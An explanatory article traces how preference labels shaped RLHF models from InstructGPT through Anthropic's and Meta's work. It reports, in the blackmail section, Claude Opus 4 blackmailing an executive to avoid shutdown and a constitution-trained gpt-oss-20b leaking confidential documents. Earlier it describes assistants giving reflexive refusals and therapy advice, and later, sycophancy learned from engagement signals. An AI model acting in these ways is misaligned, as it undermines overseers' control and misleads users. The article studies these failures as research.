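The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. The difference was larger at equal size, with labellers choosing the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, they still chose InstructGPT 71% of the time.

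The result concerns how well a model does what people ask, which GPT-3 had not been trained to do, and does not mean that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than their GPT-3 counterparts. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training.

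Another comparison gives more evidence about the effect of the data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections had many more examples, but they leaned towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing. The models also differed in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But the supervised version of InstructGPT, trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations, also did slightly better than both.

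Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

### Whose preferences

Most of the judges in these tests had also labelled the model's training data. To check whether the model had merely learned their tastes, the researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

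Surprisingly, the unscreened, held-out labellers agreed with each other more often (77.3% of the time) than the screened labellers did (72.6%). The paper does not explain why. Agreement by itself is a poor measure of label quality. The copying habit of 2019 had shown that people can agree for the wrong reasons, and labellers chosen for their sensitivity to different groups might well notice more to disagree about.

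Ouyang and colleagues listed the people whose preferences their model had learned, and did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The researchers included themselves because they had written the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. They also included OpenAI's customers, who had shaped the data by choosing what to ask. These customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so they were not typical even of people interested in language models.

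Labellers could not see who had sent a prompt or what the answer was for, so they had to infer the intention from the text. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so the dataset seldom showed where people disagreed. The researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target, even where it was known. They suggested that the views of labellers from a minority group might deserve more weight for text that mainly affects that group.

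## Anthropic's assistants and the situations their labels left out

A month after OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models, described assistants it had trained by much the same method. OpenAI's labellers had ranked answers to prompts that came mainly from customers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), labellers instead held their own conversations with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters.

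A labeller typed a message asking for help with any task that can be done entirely in text, such as editing a document or talking over a decision. The labeller then chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from the chosen one, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Labellers could show how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

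The researchers collected two datasets. For helpfulness, labellers chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to make a system misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful answer. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones. The collection became known as the HH dataset, and other researchers have since tried to estimate how many of its labels are wrong.

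### Conversations with few instructions

The researchers mostly let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller dataset they had checked more carefully. They read samples of the labellers' writing to choose whom to keep, because they expected people who wrote well and started interesting conversations to be good judges of answers too. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

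Labellers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Corrected for chance as before, these rates are 26% and 54%. But agreement was a poor guide to quality in open conversations. When the researchers had labellers review each other's work, labellers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the two answers were harder to tell apart.

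Much of the disagreement seems to have been random label error. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did, although it was trained only on the labellers' judgements. This could happen if the labellers' scattered mistakes partly cancelled out in training.

Labellers made other mistakes in the same direction. The detailed instructions warned that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites, but labellers still often preferred answers with links that did not work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test about US elections, it strongly preferred an answer that claimed to have searched Google and gave the wrong number of electors over one that admitted not knowing. The reason may be labellers' habits, or it may be that these answers were unlike the reward model's training data. Anthropic's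 researchers wrote both answers by hand, while the reward model had been trained only on answers written by models.

### Labels that showed only what to avoid

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when someone asks for help with a bank robbery. Reward models trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, especially for large models. But early in the project, many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

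Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected the red-teaming labels. "I can't answer that" is enough to get a high harmlessness score, and it is easy to learn. They wanted an assistant more like a hostage negotiator, one that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. But labellers picked the more harmful answer at each turn, which took the conversation further in a bad direction. As a result, the dataset had almost no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request after the first exchange, even if every label was accurate.

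The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have labellers choose the best answer in future. But in early trials, labellers who were trying to provoke harm while picking the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and clicked on the wrong one.

### Fresh labels each week

The labels also covered few high-quality answers. In one experiment, the researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and checked them with the second. The two models' scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model rated the policies more highly than the second did. This is a sign of reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

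Bai and colleagues responded by collecting on-policy data. For about five weeks they put their best policies into the chat interface, collected comparisons of their answers, and retrained both the reward models and the policies roughly once a week. To see whether this helped, they trained two policies with identical settings, each on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first policy's data came entirely from the project's first phase, while the second's was split equally between the first phase, answers chosen by rejection sampling, and answers from the weekly policies. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

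The number of labels was the same, so the benefit most likely came from the better answers that the newer labels compared. The researchers acknowledged that labellers may also have improved with practice. The newer labels were harder to predict. The final reward model was right 74% of the time on comparisons from the first phase, but only 67% on those from the weekly policies.

The researchers also tried to fill gaps in the prompts. They messaged their regular labellers to suggest nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, so that labellers could reward the model for contradicting the premise. InstructGPT's training prompts had rarely contained false premises.

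### A model compares the answers

Eight months later, in an experiment, Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback, meaning labels that a model produces (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*, 2022). The model followed a "constitution", which was then a short list of written principles.

Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers gave an assistant trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant recommended an app. The researchers then showed it a principle and asked it to criticise its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer in light of that criticism. They repeated the criticism and rewrite four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time,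 and used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the revised answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model, which in most runs had only been pretrained, read both answers along with one of 16 principles, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probability it gave each answer of being the better one became the label. If it gave answer A 70% and answer B 30%, the reward model's loss was lowest when A's score was higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A label that marked only A as better would have kept pushing the scores apart. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

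People still supplied a good deal.

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 from people |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 from a model |
| Prompts designed to provoke harm | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model |
| Criticisms and revisions | An assistant trained on human helpfulness labels |
| Principles and worked examples | The researchers |
| Final evaluation | People |

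Labellers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, for this evaluation the researchers told labellers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The human labels used in training predated that instruction and probably rewarded dodging. Because the people and the model that labelled the training data were given different instructions, the comparison does not show that models are better judges of harm.

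AI feedback makes the standard easier to change, because researchers can write a new sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. When the assistants were too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve. AI feedback did not prevent overoptimisation, though. Assistants trained for too long ended most answers to hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

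### Rankings by Claude and by paid workers

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, written mainly for Claude, that gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants. According to Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to produce "rankings of possible responses" for future models.

People still compare answers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of its paid workers, followed by safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also has a section on crowd workers. It is unclear what share of comparisons now comes from people and what share from models.

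Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Claude's Constitution* that recalls the therapy problem of 2022. They imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this does not serve the person. They worry that Claude would learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, a narrow set of labels can affect behaviour well outside the situations it covers.

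### Blackmail and chat training

By 2025 developers were using models as agents, which take actions through tools such as email instead of only answering questions. Anthropic tested how agents behave in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

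*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, considers three explanations for the bad behaviour. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or it might have come from pretraining and not been corrected by later training. The researchers concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data that included no agentic tool use. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from pretraining text, including science fiction about rebellious machines.

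To test this, Anthropic trained a small model with a smaller version of its later training, focused on alignment data. The rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That would make sense if chat training had taught good behaviour to the character called Claude more than to AI systems in general.

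The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour with different sets of examples. They measured the results on three honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Approximate size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
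| Similar honeypots in which the model resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with the same reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

For the examples with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about its values while it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. The advice examples were ordinary chats. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude wrote the answers, then a fresh copy of Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

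Kutasov and colleagues tried a different remedy, aimed at what the model had learned from pretraining. They trained models on model-written documents about the constitution and model-written stories about admirable AI systems. In a separate experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail or similar temptations. The better-behaved models continued to behave better than the others throughout later reinforcement learning.

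Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original evaluation. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios that resembled it, so their scores are weaker evidence of how they behave in other situations. In situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

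A label is wrong when the judgement it records is mistaken, such as a preference for an answer with an invented link. Labels can also be missing, when nobody made a judgement because the situation or kind of answer never came up. A dataset's coverage is the range of situations and answers its labels include. Checking labels one at a time cannot measure coverage, because it depends on the whole dataset.

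Wrong and missing labels need different remedies. A second labeller can catch a wrong label, and further labels may outweigh it, but neither fills in a missing one. Labelling more chats in the same interface would not have taught a reward model how an agent should treat Kyle's emails. Researchers usually find such gaps by testing the trained model in new situations. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for misbehaviour during training, and that assessment revealed the blackmail problem.

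A correct label can also go out of date. Under the 2022 instructions, labellers were supposed to reward an assistant for admitting that it could not look up the price of a flight. That was right for a model without internet access, but would be a poor lesson for one with a search tool.

### Was coverage the limit?

The reward model provides the most direct evidence of the gap in the labels. Before training on the honeypot examples, the researchers needed to remove those in which the model had misbehaved. A language model with written instructions did this reasonably well. Selecting examples by the score of the reward model used for RLHF gave worse results. The researchers believe this reward model had not learned to recognise good behaviour in such a setting. If so, the gap had carried over from the labels into the model meant to predict the labellers' judgements.

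Another experiment kept the users' harmful requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and used more varied background instructions. Misbehaviour on the honeypots then fell faster during training. This supports the coverage explanation, because the requests had not changed. But the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together. They also describe the improvement as "small but significant" in their results section, although they say in their introduction that misbehaviour fell substantially.

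Other results suggest that the problem was not only a lack of examples from agent tasks. Thousands of examples of agents resisting temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The advice chats nearly eliminated it, although no agent in them faced a dilemma of its own, so chat data was not too limited in itself. The original data seems to have lacked explanations of why an action is right, which the model could apply in other settings.

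The quality of the examples also mattered. Rewriting the advice lowered misbehaviour from 19% to 1% on the same kinds of prompts, so coverage of situations cannot account for the difference. The examples in the first honeypot set taught too little even though the model had made an acceptable choice in every one, so quality here does not mean agreement or accuracy.

The study does less to rule out that training for other skills contributed to the behaviour. Anthropic's small training run used mostly alignment data, and the later reinforcement learning experiments used only tasks that targeted harmlessness. Neither included the full range of tasks that reward a production model for getting things done. The experiments show that alignment training failed to remove the behaviour, but they cannot show that nothing else made it worse. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their remedies to stop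 a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports that caution, finding that training on model-written documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat.

Training on a constitution can also go wrong. In an agent test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b, both trained on written rules, forwarded confidential documents to an outside address. The original model declined when given the same prompt. These individual examples do not show how often this happens, but they are a reason not to assume that Anthropic's results will carry over to other models and constitutions.

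The study is good evidence that accurate chat labels can leave a model unprepared for new kinds of work. It is weaker evidence about what human labellers could have done, because its new training examples came from models. Nobody tried asking people to compare agents' actions in these dilemmas and training a model on their choices in the usual way.

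## Meta's repeated rounds of labelling, from Llama 2 to CharacterFlywheel

The blackmail tests revealed situations that Anthropic's labels had never covered. A less dramatic version of this problem arises whenever RLHF works, because the improved model writes kinds of answers that no labeller has judged. Meta has described three projects that dealt with this by repeatedly going back to labellers. Two of them produced the open models Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). The third, described in March 2026, trained the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's social apps.

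### Why labels go stale

Suppose a policy's early answers about why the sky is blue differ mainly in whether they mention Rayleigh scattering, and labellers prefer the ones that do. The reward model learns to score those answers highly, and training makes the policy mention scattering every time. The answers then differ in other ways, such as whether they correctly say that shorter wavelengths scatter more. The old labels are still correct, but few of them cover these new differences, so the reward model's scores become closer to guesses.

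More labels on the old policy's answers would not necessarily help, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues mathematically. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and unlimited labels would make it the best available approximation for the answers it was trained on. Once the policy produces different answers, another approximation would fit them better, and training against the old one may never reach the best policy. The theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours labelling answers close to the current policy's, though it gives no rule for how many labels to buy.

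Demonstrations are less vulnerable. Lambert points out that developers train a pretrained model on them directly, and the training loss does not contrast good answers with bad ones.

Even with fresh labels in each round, some of the reward model's errors can go uncorrected. The policy writes the answers used to train the next reward model, which is then used to train the next policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives some kind of answer a low score and the policy therefore stops producing it, labellers will no longer see such answers and cannot correct the score.

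### A small set of demonstrations

Meta's researchers began training Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, on public collections of instructions and answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of these examples lacked variety and quality. The researchers set aside millions and paid labellers to carefully write several thousand new ones, which "notably improved" the results, although they give no figures. They stopped at 27,540 examples. Data from different suppliers led to markedly different models, so they advise developers to check the data they buy.

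The researchers then compared 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the model they had trained. The model's answers were often just as good, so the researchers shifted their effort to collecting human comparisons of answers.

They also gave a general reason for the shift. A model that imitates demonstrations learns from the worst writing in the set as well as the best, and cannot do better than the most skilled labellers. Training on comparisons does not have this limit. The researchers did not test the argument directly, but OpenAI's summarisers had already written better summaries than those in their demonstrations.

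For Llama 2, Meta applied the slogan "Quality Is All You Need" to demonstrations but not to comparisons. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate as the number grew. It also added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. These pairs came from other models, but they did no measurable harm.

### Fourteen weekly batches

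The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. A labeller wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Labellers started with simple prompts and moved to harder ones. Before each new round of training, the researchers collected comparisons of the latest models' answers, as Anthropic had. They often paired the previous model's answers with the new one's, so the labelling also tested whether the new model was better.

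Labellers graded each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Instead of discarding the grade, as Anthropic mostly had, the researchers used it to add a margin m to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad − m)

In the sky example, the reward model scores answer A 1.5 points above answer B, so if the labeller prefers A, the loss without a margin is 0.20. If the labeller calls A significantly better and the margin for that grade is 3, the loss rises to 1.70, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. For a negligible preference the margin is 0, so the loss stays at 0.20.

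In *Llama 2*'s test of helpfulness comparisons, these margins raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%, and accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%. The average is low because many pairs were close to ties, on which the reward model did little better than chance. Near-ties became much more common from batch to batch because both answers came from better models. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall between batches even if the reward model hasn't become worse.

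### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Anthropic had trained a reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Meta's researchers thought the conflict between the two goals might make a single model less accurate, so they gave labellers separate instructions for each and trained two reward models. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

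For safety comparisons, labellers also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the pairs both answers were unsafe, so the preference only identified the less bad one. The researchers excluded any pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer answer.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers used only one of the two scores for each answer. They used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety model gave the answer less than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer with clear instructions for making a bomb could therefore earn nothing for its clarity. On a test set, the 0.15 cut-off caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it caught were unsafe.

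### Rejection sampling first, then PPO

The researchers trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF. Up to the fourth, they used only rejection sampling. After that, they ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller ones learned from its best answers.

The third version, which learned only from answers that the second had written, was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse. From then on, the researchers mixed in the best answers from all earlier versions. They report that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but again give no figures. Labels on recent answers keep a reward model accurate, but a policy that imitates only recent answers can lose skills that those answers don't use.

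In the final evaluation, people preferred the largest model's answers to ChatGPT's 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, so the two were about even. The test had no prompts about coding or reasoning.

A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and simplified parts of the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the researchers dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. They also discarded every pair in the two weakest grades of preference. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had got better results by keeping its low-confidence labels, but Meta had far more comparisons, so losing some was less of a risk. Meta did not publish a test of whether discarding them helped.

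Llama 3's labellers could also edit the better answer or prompt the model to improve it. The edited answer ranked above the chosen answer, which ranked above the rejected one. The researchers trained the reward model on all their comparisons but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. DPO replaced PPO because it needed less computation and worked better.

### A product that measures engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta applied repeated labelling to a product in daily use. People on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create a character with a name, traits and instructions, and others can chat with it. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, Meta trained 15 versions of the language model behind these characters. It tested the first seven mostly in-house, launched the product publicly in July 2024, and then released eight more.

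The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user uses the product at all. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who are active. The team tested each new version in an A/B test, giving it to a random tenth of users for a week while another tenth kept the old one. Results are relative changes, so if people used the product on two days a week on average, an 8.8% lift in breadth would raise that to about 2.2 days.

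The team could not train on engagement directly, because no formula relates the text of an answer to whether the user comes back the next day. It used labellers' preferences as the main substitute.

### From a conversation to a label

The product generated far more conversations than anyone could label, so Nie and colleagues chose which to label in three steps. They first removed conversations that failed safety or privacy checks. They then used a language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and removed near-duplicates. Finally, they balanced the sample by language, region, length, difficulty and what the user seemed to want. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening exchanges, and no character could supply more than 3%.

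In static labelling, labellers read a finished conversation and judged the last answer. In interactive labelling, they chatted with a character and judged its answers turn by turn. They judged which of two answers was more engaging, answered questions about quality, and rewrote poor answers. Two questions stayed the same throughout: whether the character had refused a reasonable request, and whether it was repeating a stock phrase. In a separate task, labellers mildly provoked characters to see whether they would stick to their instructions.

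The researchers filtered out some pairs based on differences in length or emoji count, so that the reward model would not learn to favour these features for their own sake.

### Two reward models and three stages of training

The team trained two kinds of reward model on the comparisons. The pointwise model, which is the ordinary kind, scores one answer at a time. The pairwise model takes two answers and predicts which one a labeller would choose. It can detect details that matter only when the answers are compared, but it cannot score a single answer. The team used the pointwise model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to help evaluate new versions.

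For rejection sampling, the team picked a suitable model for each prompt and kept the best answer only if its score passed a fixed threshold, so a prompt with no good answers contributed nothing. But the comparison loss does not make scores comparable across prompts, and Nie and colleagues found that long conversations systematically got lower scores. A single threshold would tend to exclude more of these conversations.

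Each version then went through three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning started from Llama 3.1 70B. Its examples included the selected answers, rebuilt from recent conversations for each version, along with safety data, examples of using tools, and Llama 3.1's own training data to preserve general skills.
- DPO on a small set of comparisons served as a patch for urgent problems of safety and style.
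- Online reinforcement learning had the policy write new answers for the pointwise model to score. The team first used an online form of DPO and later switched to GRPO, which raised breadth by 1.52% in an A/B test.

The reinforcement learning optimised one answer at a time, with the preceding conversation held fixed. The team first chose prompts on which the policy's average score was low, assuming that these were hard. But long conversations score low anyway, so this method selected four times too many romantic and other role-play prompts. The team then switched to prompts on which the policy's answers varied widely in score.

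Some faults did not come from the labels or the reward model. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model could not reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and began cleaning up the prompts as well.

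### Reward models a month later

Nie and colleagues kept adding new batches of comparisons and retraining the reward model. They then tested each reward model on every batch, including those collected after its training. These are the results for static labelling, where guessing would score 50%.

| Latest batch used in training | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
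| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% of the time on the October batch, collected less than four weeks later, losing about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. On interactive comparisons, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Harder pairs cannot explain the drop, because the October model scored 72.1% on the October batch.

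This is unusually direct evidence that labels become outdated, but a change of policy may not be the only cause, because the product was changing too. Between the September and October batches, Meta released a version whose characters could send pictures without being asked. The sharp drop also suggests that the reward models may have been learning features peculiar to each batch as well as more lasting patterns in what people find engaging.

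Old labels kept some value. The December model, trained on all the batches, did slightly better on September's comparisons than the September model had. The researchers credit this to keeping their instructions to labellers nearly constant, so that labels from different months did not contradict each other.

They also tested the effect of recent prompts on the policy itself. Starting from the same model, they ran reinforcement learning once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Because the experiment varied the conversations rather than the labels, it supports training close to the current policy in general but is weaker evidence about how often to buy new comparisons.

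*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter model with different labelling schedules. One method, which collected all the labels on the original policy's answers, needed more than 200,000 comparisons to match what another achieved with fewer than 20,000. The more efficient method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. It also selected the pairs on which 100 variants of the reward model disagreed most, so fresh labels account for only part of the tenfold reduction. A larger reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels and graded the results. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently a policy can learn one judge's preferences, but it would also have counted learning that judge's systematic errors as success.

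### Three labels for every pair

Engagement is a matter of taste, and labellers often disagreed. To find out how much this mattered, Nie and colleagues had three people independently label each of a set of pairs from user conversations. The researchers then made three training sets. The first kept only the pairs on which all three people agreed, the second kept all three labels for every pair, and the third kept one randomly chosen label per pair. They trained both kinds of reward model on each set and tested them against one randomly chosen label per pair and, separately, against unanimous labels only.

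| Labels used in training | Pointwise, random-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, random-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test, training on any of the sets improved accuracy by about four to six percentage points, and the choice of set changed accuracy by less than one point. On the random-label test, most of that improvement disappeared, and two of the three pointwise models looked no better than the baseline.

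Noisy labels do more damage in a test than in training. Suppose 70% of test labels are right. A reward model is then marked correct when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If its true accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, its measured accuracy rises only from 56% to 60%. In training, random errors on many pairs partly cancel out.

Requiring agreement also discards data. If each labeller were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would agree on only 37% of pairs, although 93% of those labels would be right. The unanimous training set was therefore cleaner but probably much smaller, and the two effects may have offset each other. The experiment did not hold the number of pairs constant, so clean labels may still be better than noisy ones when the number of pairs is the same. The result does suggest that a team with a fixed budget should label more pairs once each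 for training and save repeated labelling for the test set.

Unanimous pairs are probably also easier, which would help explain why even the baseline did eight points better on them. Annotators can also agree unanimously and still be systematically wrong, as the copying habit of 2019 showed. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement than a subjective task like theirs.

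### The failure of version 12

Before each release, the team calculated how often the reward model preferred the new version's answers to the previous version's. For version 12, in November 2024, this win rate reached 70.7% on user conversations, the highest until then, but in the A/B test breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
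|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues diagnosed reward overoptimisation, which later experiments with known right answers measure more exactly. Reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores were unreliable. The pairwise model also preferred version 12, 66.8% of the time, so its results gave no clear warning. Both reward models learned from labellers' comparisons, so they may well have made similar errors.

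The team decided to keep future win rates, as judged by the reward model, below 65% and ideally at about 60%, and to treat higher rates as a reason for suspicion. CharacterFlywheel says that versions 13 to 15 all kept to this limit and did well, but its own figures show that version 14, one of the most successful releases, had a win rate of 68.1%. Version 11, which came before the rule, had also passed 65% and done very well.

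The gap between the win rates on user and internal conversations looks like a better warning sign. Version 12 was the only version with a win rate well above 50% on user conversations and clearly below 50% on internal ones. The researchers also watch for such gaps, but one failure among eight releases is not enough to set a threshold for either sign. The fall in depth was itself barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 5.6%.

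The paper's figures show that seven of the eight releases increased breadth and seven increased depth, but only six increased both, one fewer than its headline result states. Some of the changes were also too small to distinguish from chance. Not all of the improvement came from better labels. Adding image generation to version 9 raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version, about as much as the whole release did.

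### Four problems with user reactions

Since engagement was the goal, it might seem natural to skip the labellers and learn from the users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including love emojis, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. Predictions of replies and thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference reward model about which versions were better. But the team found four reasons not to use such predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning:

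- People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and waited for the concrete answer that followed. A model of thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up often came at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model could learn to reward flattery. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
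- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- Predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little on the latest answer.

The last two problems show an advantage of comparisons. Both answers in a comparison follow the same conversation, so its topic and the user's mood cannot explain why a labeller preferred one of them. A thumbs-up, however, reflects both the answer and its circumstances. A model that has mainly learned to recognise the circumstances will score every answer in a conversation similarly, so the policy will learn little from its scores about which answer is best.

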